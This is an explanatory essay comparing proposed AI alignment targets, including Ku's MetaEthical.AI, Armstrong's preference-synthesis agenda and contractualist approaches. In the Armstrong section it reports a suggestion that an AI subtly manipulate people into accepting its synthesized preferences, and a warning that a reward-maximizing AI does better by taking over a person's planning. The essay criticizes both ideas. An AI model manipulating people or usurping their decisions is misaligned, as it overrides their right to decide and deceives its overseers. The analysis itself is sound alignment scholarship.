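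The last two requirements are a form of charity, the principle that an interpreter should prefer a reading on which people are mostly reasonable. Suppose a smoker named Nadia wants cigarettes, walks to a shop, and finds it closed. She may have thought the shop was open, or she may have known it was closed and gone anyway. Both readings fit her walk, but a charitable interpreter prefers the first. Armstrong has shown that behavior alone cannot settle what a person values, so it matters that compression and the match with her brain narrow the choice further. In a discussion of consciousness, Ku defended charity on the ground that an interpreter needs a compelling reason to treat someone as speaking falsely nearly all the time.

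A reading can be charitable in this sense without being kind, and a charitable reading of a murderer may be that he is coherent and wants people dead. Charity can also go too far. An interpreter who assumed that Nadia always does what serves her preferences would conclude, each time she lit a cigarette, that she had nothing to regret. Ku limits this problem by looking for preferences at more than one level.

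### Giving the symbols a meaning

So far the algorithm is only a pattern of symbols. One of them makes Nadia go to the shop, but nothing connects it with cigarettes. Ku starts from sense data, such as a patch of white or the smell of smoke, each of which refers to its own occurrence. Ku then builds the other meanings from these using logic and causation. Nadia's symbol for a cigarette might mean "whatever causes this white shape, this smell and this feeling in the throat".

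The AI may attribute such a meaning only if that meaning explains the brain better than one about sensations alone. One sign of this would be that the brain reasons according to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's rules for causal models. Each symbol then has what philosophers call an intension, a rule that determines what the symbol refers to in any possible world. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals in the actual world but differ in intension. Finally, the program uses its model of the world to find what each symbol refers to, so that it can compare people whose brains use different symbols.

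A reader argued that the meaning of desires depends on a person's surroundings as well as the brain. For example, nobody can tell whether a thermostat's goal is a warm room or a cool one without knowing whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a superintelligence that first met a person whose brain was wired for constant pleasure might decide that humans value pleasant brain states, while one that first met humans in their ancestral environment might decide that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that people refer to outside things by reasoning about causes. The program also takes into account how a brain would respond to every possible input, so the situation in which the AI finds someone should matter less than the reader feared.

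False ideas are harder to handle. Another reader suggested that people's models might not match the real world, and that the closest match might not be what they meant. For example, Yudkowsky's Fred hoped to become a celestial being. If his idea of one amounts to "whatever causes the visions that mystics describe", the closest real match might be a kind of seizure.

### Preferences about preferences

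Nadia wants a cigarette. This is a first-order preference because it is about what happens in the world. She also thinks she should keep only the desires that hold up when she honestly considers the harm they do to her and her children. This standard is a higher-order preference, or meta-preference. In Ku's program, a first-order utility function scores outcomes, while a higher-order utility function scores decisions about what to value and how to decide.

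Ku thinks people are trying to apply these higher-order standards when they ask what they ought to value. The program identifies the standards in each brain but does not prescribe them. Ku suspects that for humans the standards amount to some kind of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their values until the values fit together.

People can state a higher-order preference they don't have. Nadia might say she wishes she didn't want to smoke, but only because she believes it is good to think so. The program can in principle tell the difference, since it considers her responses to all possible inputs. If the stated preference would never change what she values in any situation, including it in the algorithm doesn't help explain her responses.

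### Which changes count as rational

Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made better higher-order decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". A change of value is rational to the extent that it comes from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. A change from any other cause is a distortion, and Ku expects noise, bias and mere association to be common causes.

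Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but she came to think the brain was too messy for this. Her program instead simulates every possible continuation of a person and combines the utility functions of these future selves. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the higher-order standards, that avoid unrelated distortion (which Ku calls "agential identity"), and that are more likely to happen.

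Her formula is complicated, but multiplying the three weights gives a rough idea of how it works. The numbers below are invented.

| What happens to Nadia | Likelihood | Meets her standards | Agential identity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She looks honestly at what smoking costs and stops wanting to smoke | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0810 |
| She goes on smoking and never thinks about it | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0540 |
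| Advertisements make smoking seem glamorous, and she drops her standard | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0058 |
| A head injury ends the craving, along with her love for her children | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

If only likelihood counted, 89% of the weight would favor smoking. With all three weights, about 58% favors not wanting to smoke. The head injury contributes almost nothing, although it removes the desire Nadia wanted to lose.

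The cause of a change therefore matters as well as its direction. Suppose Nadia moves to a town where nobody smokes, and her craving fades because nothing reminds her of smoking. If she moved for a job, the change is a distortion, even though she welcomes it. If she moved to quit, the change comes from her own standard and counts as rational.

The example also shows how much the result depends on likelihood. If Nadia's chance of ever looking honestly at her smoking were 5% instead of 10%, and her chance of going on as before rose by the same amount, about 61% of the weight would favor smoking. Her standards would be the same, but her rational values would differ because she would be less likely to follow those standards. The likelihood weight presumably keeps bizarre continuations from having much influence, but it also lets some of the weakness that the procedure is meant to correct affect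 the result.

CEV improves everyone in the same ways, by giving them more knowledge, faster thinking and further growth. In Ku's design, people learn more or think longer only as far as their own standards call for it. This makes the resulting values more clearly their own, but it gives less protection against people whose standards don't call for learning more or thinking longer.

### From one brain to many

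Ku combines people's values using what economists call a social welfare function. It takes each person's rational utility function, expressed in terms of real things in the world, and finds what she describes as a center of gravity between them.

A reader noticed that Ku's rule used only the order in which people rank outcomes. If someone prefers a ban on smoking to a tax, and a tax to no law, we can't tell from that order whether they would choose a certain tax or a coin toss between a ban and no law. An AI that has to act under uncertainty needs this information. Ku agreed and said she would have people rank lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached.

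The same reader pointed out that the compromise depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. For example, if the rule measures disagreement by counting places in a ranking, listing a tax collected on Mondays and a tax collected on Tuesdays as separate outcomes would put a ban one place further from no law. The compromise might then change even though nobody cares about the day. Ku answered that the first version assumes a correct list of outcomes, from the oracle or from the AI's own model of the world.

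### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked Ku to compare her design with Christiano's 2012 formalization. He liked that Christiano's was more neutral about metaethics and was not convinced by the stronger assumptions in Ku's. The person in Christiano's formalization can study metaethics for a thousand years before answering, so the designers do not have to settle it first. If Ku's metaethical theory is wrong, her AI will pursue the wrong goal even if the program runs as designed.

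Ku replied that Christiano's neutrality has serious drawbacks. His approach would simulate the whole person, including biases that have nothing to do with moral reasoning, and the simulated people might stagnate, slowly go mad or turn into different people. She compared precautions against each of these problems to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to a faulty model of the planets. She preferred to understand moral reasoning precisely and extrapolate only that. She was also unwilling to trust anyone's morality when the stakes were so high, since even the most virtuous people in history look seriously flawed in hindsight.

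Ku accepted that a theory fixed in code might be brittle and suggested safeguards. People could check whether their concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program, and the AI could show its work and try its methods on unrelated philosophical problems. Ideally, the theory would correct itself over time. These are sensible tests, but the first relies on Ku's own account of what concepts mean, so a mistake in that account could spoil both the goal and the check. Dai has since advised people not to trust their metaethical ideas enough to build highly consequential systems on them. He compares this to cryptography, where people are free to invent new ciphers but shouldn't rely on them until experts have reviewed them.

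Dai also doubted that people's moral views follow from fundamental norms. He thought the norms leave a lot open, and that a person's surroundings, especially competition for status, determine much of the rest. He suggested that many people might now be playing status games that make them want to keep their moral views from changing through further reflection, and asked how the program would handle them.

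Ku agreed that status influences people's moral views, but she saw this as one more distortion for the program to avoid. In her theory, people's conscious desires count for little unless they fit the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. This answer works for someone who opposes an idea only because friends would disapprove, if that reason conflicts with the person's own standards. It does not work if status has shaped the standards themselves. Suppose a man's deepest standard is never to question what his community believes. A future in which he questions it scores badly, and the program treats his refusal to reflect as rational. Ku's answer also does not help where the standards really leave a question open, because removing the distortions then leaves several answers and no reason to choose one.

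### Messy brains and unclear distortions

Ku's change of method suggests that a real brain may not match any simple algorithm. A simple algorithm will get some of the brain's behavior wrong, while one that gets everything right may be nearly as complicated as the brain. The program selects the algorithm with the best overall fit, so it will always return one, even if that fit is poor.

The reader who brought up the thermostat made a related point about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle. The demon could predict which button a person will press without attributing any beliefs or desires to them. Ku holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role, and she uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent. The reader accepted that such explanations can be better but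 asked, "better explanation for whom?"

The requirements in Ku's program partly answer that question. A demon with no use for a short description could still calculate which one is shortest. But the reader wanted the demon to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or desire, not Ku's. He would also have preferred an AI that infers preferences from all kinds of data about humans and does not have to read them from brains. Ku saw no conflict, because a practical AI could use any evidence as long as it had an accurate concept of what it was estimating.

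Another participant asked Ku how to tell a distortion from a rational value, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and thought that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku said she could only repeat her definition, that a distortion is a change the higher-order standards do not govern. A standard that loses to other standards is not a distortion, but more like a good reason outweighed by stronger ones. She did not expect to remove people's individuality, because she doesn't believe in norms that bind every possible agent. She expected humans to share many standards because of their common evolution but differ in some because of their upbringing.

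Ku's definition is clear enough for the head injury and the move to a new town, but ordinary changes usually have mixed causes. Suppose Nadia looks honestly at her smoking because her father has just died of lung cancer. She judges it by her own standard, but grief determines when she does so and perhaps how harshly. The program has to express that mixture as a number, and dividing the influence differently between her standard and her grief could change the result.

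### What became of the project

Ku answered questions about MetaEthical.AI at an AI and philosophy working group at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 2019. In April 2021 she posted a 25-minute talk explaining its principles in less technical detail, with questions from Armstrong and an AI safety reading group. Her forum page lists no later post on the project, though it lists another on finding the concepts inside an AI model.

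The code is still only a definition, and nobody can run it on a brain. Ku wrote automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, generally the easier ones, and found mostly minor bugs. She knew of only one step that no computer could carry out in principle, finding the shortest possible description of something, and a finite approximation could replace that step. A computer could run the rest in principle, but it would take an astronomical amount of time.

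Her few readers have disagreed about the proposal. One ranked it with CEV and Christiano's later work as a milestone, and thought it conceivable that it would be sufficient once someone built a version that used approximate models. Another spent about an hour on it and still had trouble working out what it did. Leake's 2023 list of formal goals, *formal alignment: what it is, and some proposals*, lists it as "describing ethics directly, i think?" A commenter on that list objected that the outcome would depend on which AI pursued the goal, because Ku's design describes the agent's machinery. This seems to be a misreading, because the program mainly analyzes the machinery of human brains and produces a utility function that any capable maximizer could use.

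### The objections to CEV

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) describes evaluating a goal by asking what would happen if someone successfully gave it to an extremely powerful AI. Ku's AI would not need people to agree, because their values have a center of gravity even when they are far apart. This avoids the problem of convergence, but the AI would act on disputed questions that CEV would leave alone. If many people's standards endorsed cruelty, the compromise would move towards it, and Ku's design has no Last Judge to reject the result.

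Like CEV, the design contains free choices. Someone has to decide how to weigh compression against coherence, how to combine the three weights, and which aggregation rule to use. The code at least makes those choices visible. Ku calls it a scaffold and invites people to replace any part with a different philosophical theory, although a replacement might change what the AI does.

Ku has a better answer than Yudkowsky to Rosati's objection that people may reject what an idealized self would want. Nadia loses her desire to smoke because of a standard she already holds, so the result connects with something she cares about. But the program relies on standards that people appeal to implicitly, and they may not recognize some of them. Nadia would then have to trust the program's conclusion that a value was hers.

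The practical obstacles are as great as for CEV. The AI needs a complete causal model of the world, and somebody has to pick out the brains in that model as an input to Ku's program. Whoever does this decides whose values count. The definition covers only adults, so somebody also has to decide where adulthood begins.

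## Synthesizing a person's preferences: Stuart Armstrong's agenda

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for building one person's utility function out of many small comparisons. He had already helped to prove that inferring preferences from behavior requires some assumption of the kind Ku's program makes when it relies on charity to choose among rival explanations of the same brain.

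### Four explanations of one slice of cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish two things that lie behind what a person does. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. Together they produce a policy π, which describes what the person would do in every situation:

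p(R) = π.

An observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this by assuming that people choose well apart from random mistakes. But people also repeat the same mistakes. If a dieter eats cake every evening, an AI that expects only random mistakes will conclude that she wants it.

Suppose that Lena, who is on a diet, accepts a slice of cake. Several pairs of reward and planner explain this equally well.

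| What Lena wants | How she turns wants into actions | What an AI would do to serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She does what she wants most | Bring more cake |
| Good health | She means to refuse but gives in when cake is in front of her | Keep cake out of the house |
| To go without cake | She always does the opposite of what she wants | Take away whatever she chooses |
| Nothing | She eats cake regardless | Leave her alone |

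The explanation in which Lena does the opposite of what she wants sounds absurd, but anyone can construct one like it for any person. Let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so reversing both the wants and the planning leaves the behavior unchanged.

Watching Lena for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and they show that any reward function is still compatible with her policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. Acting cautiously does not protect the AI either. Regret is the gap between the reward the AI could have earned for a person and the reward it did earn. Adapting an earlier result, they show that for every policy the AI might follow, some reward function makes its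 regret at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces Lena's whole policy, so no pair that fits her can be much shorter than the policy itself. A pair that explains nothing needs only the policy and a line or two more, such as "she wants nothing and does π" or "she wants to do exactly π", so empty explanations are among the shortest. Reversing any explanation adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as short as the original.

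These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the true explanation the shortest possible name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than the empty ones, mainly because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of Lena would have to state how much such irrelevant numbers sway her for each kind of purchase.

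One critic replied that the argument would undermine physics too. A theory in which the universe begins as an empty void, with a single law listing everything that then happens, also fits all the data and is hardly longer than the data. The critic added that a sensible account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behavior, which is also complicated. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it does not affect the reversal, because even if the sensible account were the shortest, its mirror image would be nearly as short.

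The comparison with physics also fails when an AI has to act on the explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. Nobody needs to choose between the two theories, since either gives the right answers. Two accounts of Lena can also predict the same behavior, but an AI that acts on the reversed one will work against her.

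### Looking inside the player's head

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and want to find the smallest set that would let an AI infer the rest from data.

They give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. The two desires are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

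If Alice ran on a program, reading it would show whether she was trying to win or lose. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below half. Reading the program works only if the parts labeled "cards" and "Bob's behavior" really represent those things. The same problem arises with a brain, whose parts have no labels. An observer could also learn about Alice from other hands she plays, but would rely on normative assumptions to interpret them.

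### Preferences in mental models

Armstrong built his agenda on one such assumption, that a person's preferences are in the mental models the person thinks with. Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) presents the plan, *Research Agenda v0.9*, as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis. Armstrong says that he chooses to call these features of a brain "preferences" and that nothing in nature forces anyone to do so.

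Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison of two situations that differ in one respect while the person holds everything else constant. "I wish I was rich" compares being rich with being poor. "I don't want to go down that alley" compares a safe walk with a mugging. Each partial preference also has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. *Partial preferences and models* gives an early definition, which Armstrong later replaced. It divides a world into two parts, with a map that recombines them. One part can hold what the person is thinking about, and the other everything the person leaves out.

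The AI has to work out what the symbols in a mental model refer to. Armstrong proposes testing whether an internal variable predicts something in the world, as Lena's thought of "cake" might predict that cake is nearby. A powerful enough search could find some odd combination of neurons that predicts almost anything, so the method also has to exclude contrived variables. Where a concept breaks down, the AI would fall back on the ideas people usually associate with it. For instance, "natural" means little on a space station, but many people associate the word with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", which still apply there.

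At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind. Armstrong fills the gaps with what he calls one-step hypotheticals, short questions about what the person would prefer in an imagined case. The AI would not have to ask them, since the definition concerns how the person would answer. The questions have to be short because a long one may persuade the person into a new preference. They may concern extreme cases, such as heaven, hell or conscious plants, but Armstrong would give those answers less weight because people know so little about them.

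CEV and Christiano's simulated deliberator rely on long reflection, which Armstrong excludes. A person's wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing could reintroduce long reflection, because the AI would then look for such theories. Armstrong therefore accepts conditional preferences only if something brief can satisfy the condition.

### Sorting the preferences

Armstrong sorts partial preferences by what they are about, because he thinks that different kinds should have different effects on the result.

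| What the preference is about | Example | How the AI would use it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Somebody should understand black holes | Adds it to a weighted sum |
| Oneself | I want to understand black holes myself | May use a rule closer to a minimum, so that other gains cannot make up for neglecting it |
| One's own preferences | I want to be more generous | Raises or lowers the weights of other preferences |
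| The synthesis | Simple preferences should count for more | Changes the way the weights combine |
| The result as a whole | The outcome should not be a siren world | People check the finished result against it |

Preferences about oneself need special care because an AI could satisfy all of someone's wishes about the world while that person's character disappeared. *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong's worked example of the agenda, gives such a preference to one of two robots sorting objects in the same room. When asked beforehand, this robot does not care which of them does the sorting. When asked halfway through, it wants to catch up with the other robot before anything else, and once it has caught up it no longer cares. Armstrong would have the AI choose between these answers using the robot's own meta-preferences, if it has any.

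Armstrong leaves unresolved how to treat preferences that apply to themselves. For example, "penalize every simple preference" is itself simple, so an AI following it would have to discount that preference too. To avoid such loops, he ranks meta-preferences and lets each apply only to those below it.

### Lena's cake, with weights

Suppose that short questions show Lena's pleasure in cake to have a weight of 5 and her concern for her health a weight of 4. She also wishes that cravings did not influence her, with a weight of 3. She can eat a whole slice, a thin slice or none. The score of each option x is

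U(x) = w₁ · Pleasure(x) + w₂ · Health(x),

where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Pleasure | Health | Score with weights 5 and 4 | Score with weights 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slice | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Thin slice | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| No cake | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The thin slice ranks highest before the AI considers her wish about cravings. Armstrong expects compromises like this to be common, because people's preferences are rarely completely opposed. He suggests that even an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent games online.

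The meta-preference then reduces the weight of the craving from 5 to 2, and no cake becomes the best option. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, meta-preferences shift the weights of other preferences in this way, but no weight can fall below zero. If Lena held the meta-preference only weakly, with a weight of 1, the craving would keep a weight of 4 and the thin slice would win again, by 4.8 to 4.

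She might also have a view about the method, for example that preferences she keeps changing her mind about should count for less. The AI could then subtract the standard deviation of her answers, a measure of how much they vary, from each weight. If that is 2 for cake and 0.5 for health, the weights become 2 and 3.5, and her weak wish about cravings is enough for no cake to beat the thin slice by 3.5 to 3.15. In Armstrong's example, the AI mixes the result of such a rule with that of the default method, so the weight the designers give the default also matters.

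The result is a utility function because Armstrong thinks utility functions are more stable than other goal systems when an agent can modify itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed soon, and would rather start from something already stable than let them drift until they settle.

Some of Lena's preferences would disappear because they rest on a mistake. If she wants to date someone because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI keeps her wishes for happiness and respect and steers her elsewhere. But Armstrong accepts that a selfish or bigoted person's utility function will be selfish or bigoted, unless the person has meta-preferences against it. Yudkowsky's Fred would probably lose his hatred of Steve, but only because he already disapproves of killing out of hatred.

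### Adequate, not ideal

Armstrong aimed for an adequate construction rather than an elegant one, because an elegant theory of what someone values might get its elegance by discarding things the person cares about. He also doubts that there is one true utility function to find, so he speaks of synthesizing preferences rather than discovering them. As a small test, he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He had no ranking in his head and had to build one from scattered comparisons. He thought he would have produced a different list in another mood.

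The designers face many choices of method, and Armstrong hopes that all the reasonable ones avoid disaster. One protection is that the AI uses all of a person's preferences, including very general ones. If a bad extrapolation from Lena's views on pain and independence began to favor killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would count against it. Armstrong also argues that a rough approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. For example, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people would obviously hate such a world, and an AI able to bring it about should recognize that.

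This is a good argument against crude failures, but it does not cover siren worlds, and a weighted sum can still let many minor preferences outweigh one important one. Armstrong urged caution about the argument and thought that a Last Judge like Yudkowsky's could be a sensible precaution. He estimated that the whole approach had at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

### Can an indirect definition define values?

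Armstrong also objected to using indirect normativity, such as Christiano's simulated deliberation, as a theory of what human values are. Deliberators may be drawn to siren worlds, give in to social pressure, or become strange in surroundings that nobody has experienced. People can already describe these failures from outside the procedure, and Armstrong reasoned that if the procedure's result could be mistaken, it cannot be what "human values" means. A better understanding of values might let an AI check for such failures automatically, and that check could become part of the definition.

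A defender replied that the people inside the procedure can also look at it from outside. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, isolate one part of the process, and examine it from another. If they can anticipate a failure, they can prevent it. Armstrong did not trust other people to notice the problems he had found, or to notice them before changing themselves. Including many kinds of deliberators would help, but would also increase the risk that the group goes wrong. Another participant thought the deliberators only needed to know some critical set of considerations at the start and could work out the rest.

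The defender's reply is a better argument about safety than about how to define values. People who can correct their errors may well reach a good answer, but calling something an error assumes a standard other than whatever they decide. Armstrong's synthesis also depends on a separate standard. He says that a finished utility function could still be good or bad by considerations that the synthesis cannot fully express, and he wants people to check it. By his own test, the synthesis does not define values either. Its advantage is that the standard for criticizing the result comes largely from the person's present preferences, which people can partly examine now.

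### Scales, questions and brains

The weights have to be on a common scale, and *Full toy model for preference learning* shows how arbitrary that scale can be. The robot in the example sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) on a conveyor belt. It dislikes seeing a blegg move along the belt, but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor. Since nothing connects the two groups of situations, the method gives them the same average value. If each of four positions on the belt is one point worse than the last, the values come out as 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, with the floor at 0. A blegg at the start of the belt then scores higher than one on the floor, though the robot never expressed such a preference. Intuitively, the belt values should start at 0 and go down. In Armstrong's example, a meta-preference that only the bins should matter removes these odd values,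 but a person might not have one that helps.

The way an AI asks its questions can also cause errors. A commenter on the example pointed out that people answering surveys find it hard to use one scale consistently for things whose value differs a thousandfold, and may not realize they are doing it badly. The commenter wanted a model of people that learns about such errors from other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann had cited research in which changing the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. Short questions limit persuasion but do not prevent these errors.

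Nobody can yet read mental models from a brain. When the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would reveal a person's preferences, Armstrong promised a post about this. The assumption that preferences are in mental models specifies what the AI should look for, but not how to recognize a mental model among billions of neurons. Armstrong thought that psychology could provide indirect evidence in the meantime, and that what people say is a fair guide where they have no reason to lie.

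Extending a partial preference to every possible world is also difficult. Armstrong first suggested that standard machine learning could do it. A reader who valued pleasant conscious experience replied that he could not say which physical systems have such experiences, and did not see how machine learning could identify them. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was inadequate for this, and said the problem belonged to the work on what mental symbols refer to.

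Other critics question whether the result should be a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Lena's weights presuppose a common scale, so the method will produce a figure for how much pleasure is worth a given risk to her health even if she cannot give one herself.

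Armstrong was most worried that people would refuse the result. He expected almost everyone to answer "no!" when a machine told them what they really prefer, even if they liked the outcome itself. He suggested involving people in the construction or, if the utility function was known to be safe, having the AI subtly manipulate them toward accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI even less. Rosati's objection to idealized values seems to apply here too, although the AI has used only the person's own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann had also warned that an AI that maximizes the reward of a person who plans badly can usually do better by taking over the planning. Nothing in their formalism represents the person's right to decide.

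### From preferences to concepts

*Full toy model for preference learning* ends with objects that the robot's preferences don't cover. If the robot meets a purple cube, it could ignore it, treat it as a "rube" (red cube) of slightly lower value, or use the spare bins for cases between "rube" and "blegg" (blue egg). All three policies give the same results for every red cube and blue egg the robot has seen. A purple icosahedron is even harder to classify, though a robot with sensitive fingers might group it with the rubes because of its sharp edges.

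Armstrong made this his main subject, calling it first model splintering, then value extrapolation, and later concept extrapolation. The AI should notice when goals that used to coincide call for different actions in a new situation, and then extend the goal as the person would want, act cautiously, or ask the person. He came to think that solving this problem was necessary, and almost sufficient, for making AI safe, because a powerful AI will create situations in which people's present values give no clear answer.

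Others thought an AI could act safely without a full synthesis of a person's preferences, either by behaving in ways that people find normal or by asking them what they prefer. Armstrong answered the first idea by noting that a very capable AI could make an ordinary-looking video whose colors happened to hypnotize one particular viewer. An AI that asks people what they prefer still has to understand what they care about to know when to ask. Asking permission to move six centimeters usually wastes people's time, but not if there is a cat between the AI and the wall. One researcher replied that a human could safely help an alien without knowing its extrapolated values, by first learning how it thinks. Armstrong doubted that this would work if the alien were strange enough. The exchange did not settle how much an AI needs to know before it can safely ask questions.

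Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded a company, Aligned AI, to develop concept extrapolation. Its best-known result concerns CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents trained this way tend to learn to run right, and they run past the coin if somebody moves it. In 2023 the company reported that its agent could handle moved coins without new reward information. This is progress on telling apart two goals that coincide in training, but CoinRun's designers know which goal is correct, and nobody knows that in the cases that led Armstrong to the subject. As of 2026, no one appears to have run the full synthesis on a real person, and the most complete example is still the robot, whose preferences Armstrong wrote himself.

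## Hypothetical agreement as the target

CEV and Armstrong's synthesis both start from what people want and try to improve on it. Other proposals accept that people want different things and look for terms everyone could agree to. Their target is hypothetical agreement, meaning what people would agree to under stated conditions of fairness, information or bargaining, even if they never meet. A good argument that people would agree can therefore be enough, whereas coherent blended volition requires actual agreement.

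In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve. Under CEV, whether the AI helps depends on whether a wiser Fred would still want Steve dead. Under hypothetical agreement, the AI does not help even if he would, because Steve would never accept terms that let Fred kill him. As with blended volition, people's wishes don't have to converge. Two people who will never share a religion can still agree that neither may force a religion on the other.

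### Rawls, Scanlon and Gauthier

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Unlike CEV, which gives people more information than they have, the veil mostly takes information away. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and only those economic inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes a dispute about whether these principles cover private corporations or only institutions with legal power to coerce. The dispute matters here because companies build most advanced AI.

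Thomas Scanlon removes the veil of ignorance, so people know who they are when they judge principles. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is weighed against the objections of other individuals, one at a time. In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and suffers painful shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Jones can reasonably reject a principle that leaves him there, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his, however many viewers there are.

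David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) assumes much less goodwill. The parties know their own interests and care nothing for one another's. They cooperate because each can gain more that way than alone, and they share the gains so that the largest fraction of their possible gain that anyone gives up is as small as possible. If one person could gain at most 100 and another at most 40, each gives up half under terms that give them 50 and 20. Gauthier also restricts what people may bring to the bargain, so that nobody profits from having first made the others worse off.

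### Fair principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He wants a fair way for people who will go on disagreeing to choose principles, rather than having designers look for the true moral theory and program it. Even someone who had found that theory could not convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on the rest.

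Gabriel expects people behind the veil to agree that AI should be safe and should not do things that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. Under a strong version of that principle, an AI would be aligned only if it helped the world's worst-off people. Gabriel thinks people would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer product and a system that runs public services.

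He also considers principles that people already share, such as human rights. Most people accept rights against violence, but these leave most of an AI's choices open. Rights to food and health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Existing codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. A survey of 84 documents that Gabriel cites found them converging on five principles, including justice and transparency, but differing substantially over what the principles meant.

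Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that doing what the user intends and being helpful, honest and harmless, two common targets for AI, are both incomplete for systems that deal with many parties in many settings. For example, an assistant that negotiates rents can follow a landlord's intentions and tell no lies, yet have no guidance on how hard to press a tenant with nowhere else to go. The article's subtitle describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", and both the tenant and the landlord have claims. In an Oxford seminar on the same work, Gabriel proposed that an AI's target should be the principles that fair processes produce, and that these should vary with the context.

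### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea of a single AI that serves humanity's combined preferences. They think nobody could compute what such an AI should do, no developer able to build it has an incentive to make it impartial, and it would concentrate enormous power. They expect people to have many AI systems and negotiate norms for each according to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should serve its user without harming other people, and when the user faces a hard choice, it should help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best.

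Their example of copyright shows how this differs from adding up preferences. If most users would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, a designer who counts preferences would allow it. One who follows Scanlon might instead give copyright holders a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that lets everyone else copy their work.

When people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI can follow norms people would hypothetically accept. If a system barely affects anyone outside the group using it, each group can run its own. Disagreement is dangerous mainly where one group's AI seriously harms others, and there they hope people will at least settle on minimum safety standards. They also think people can agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

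That is plausible for cars and assistants, but it depends on people being able to renegotiate a norm that works badly and enforce the new one. CEV was meant for an AI that people might be unable to correct. If a single system became that powerful, its role would cover almost everything, and norms designed for separate roles would give it much less guidance.

### Approximating an ideal bargain

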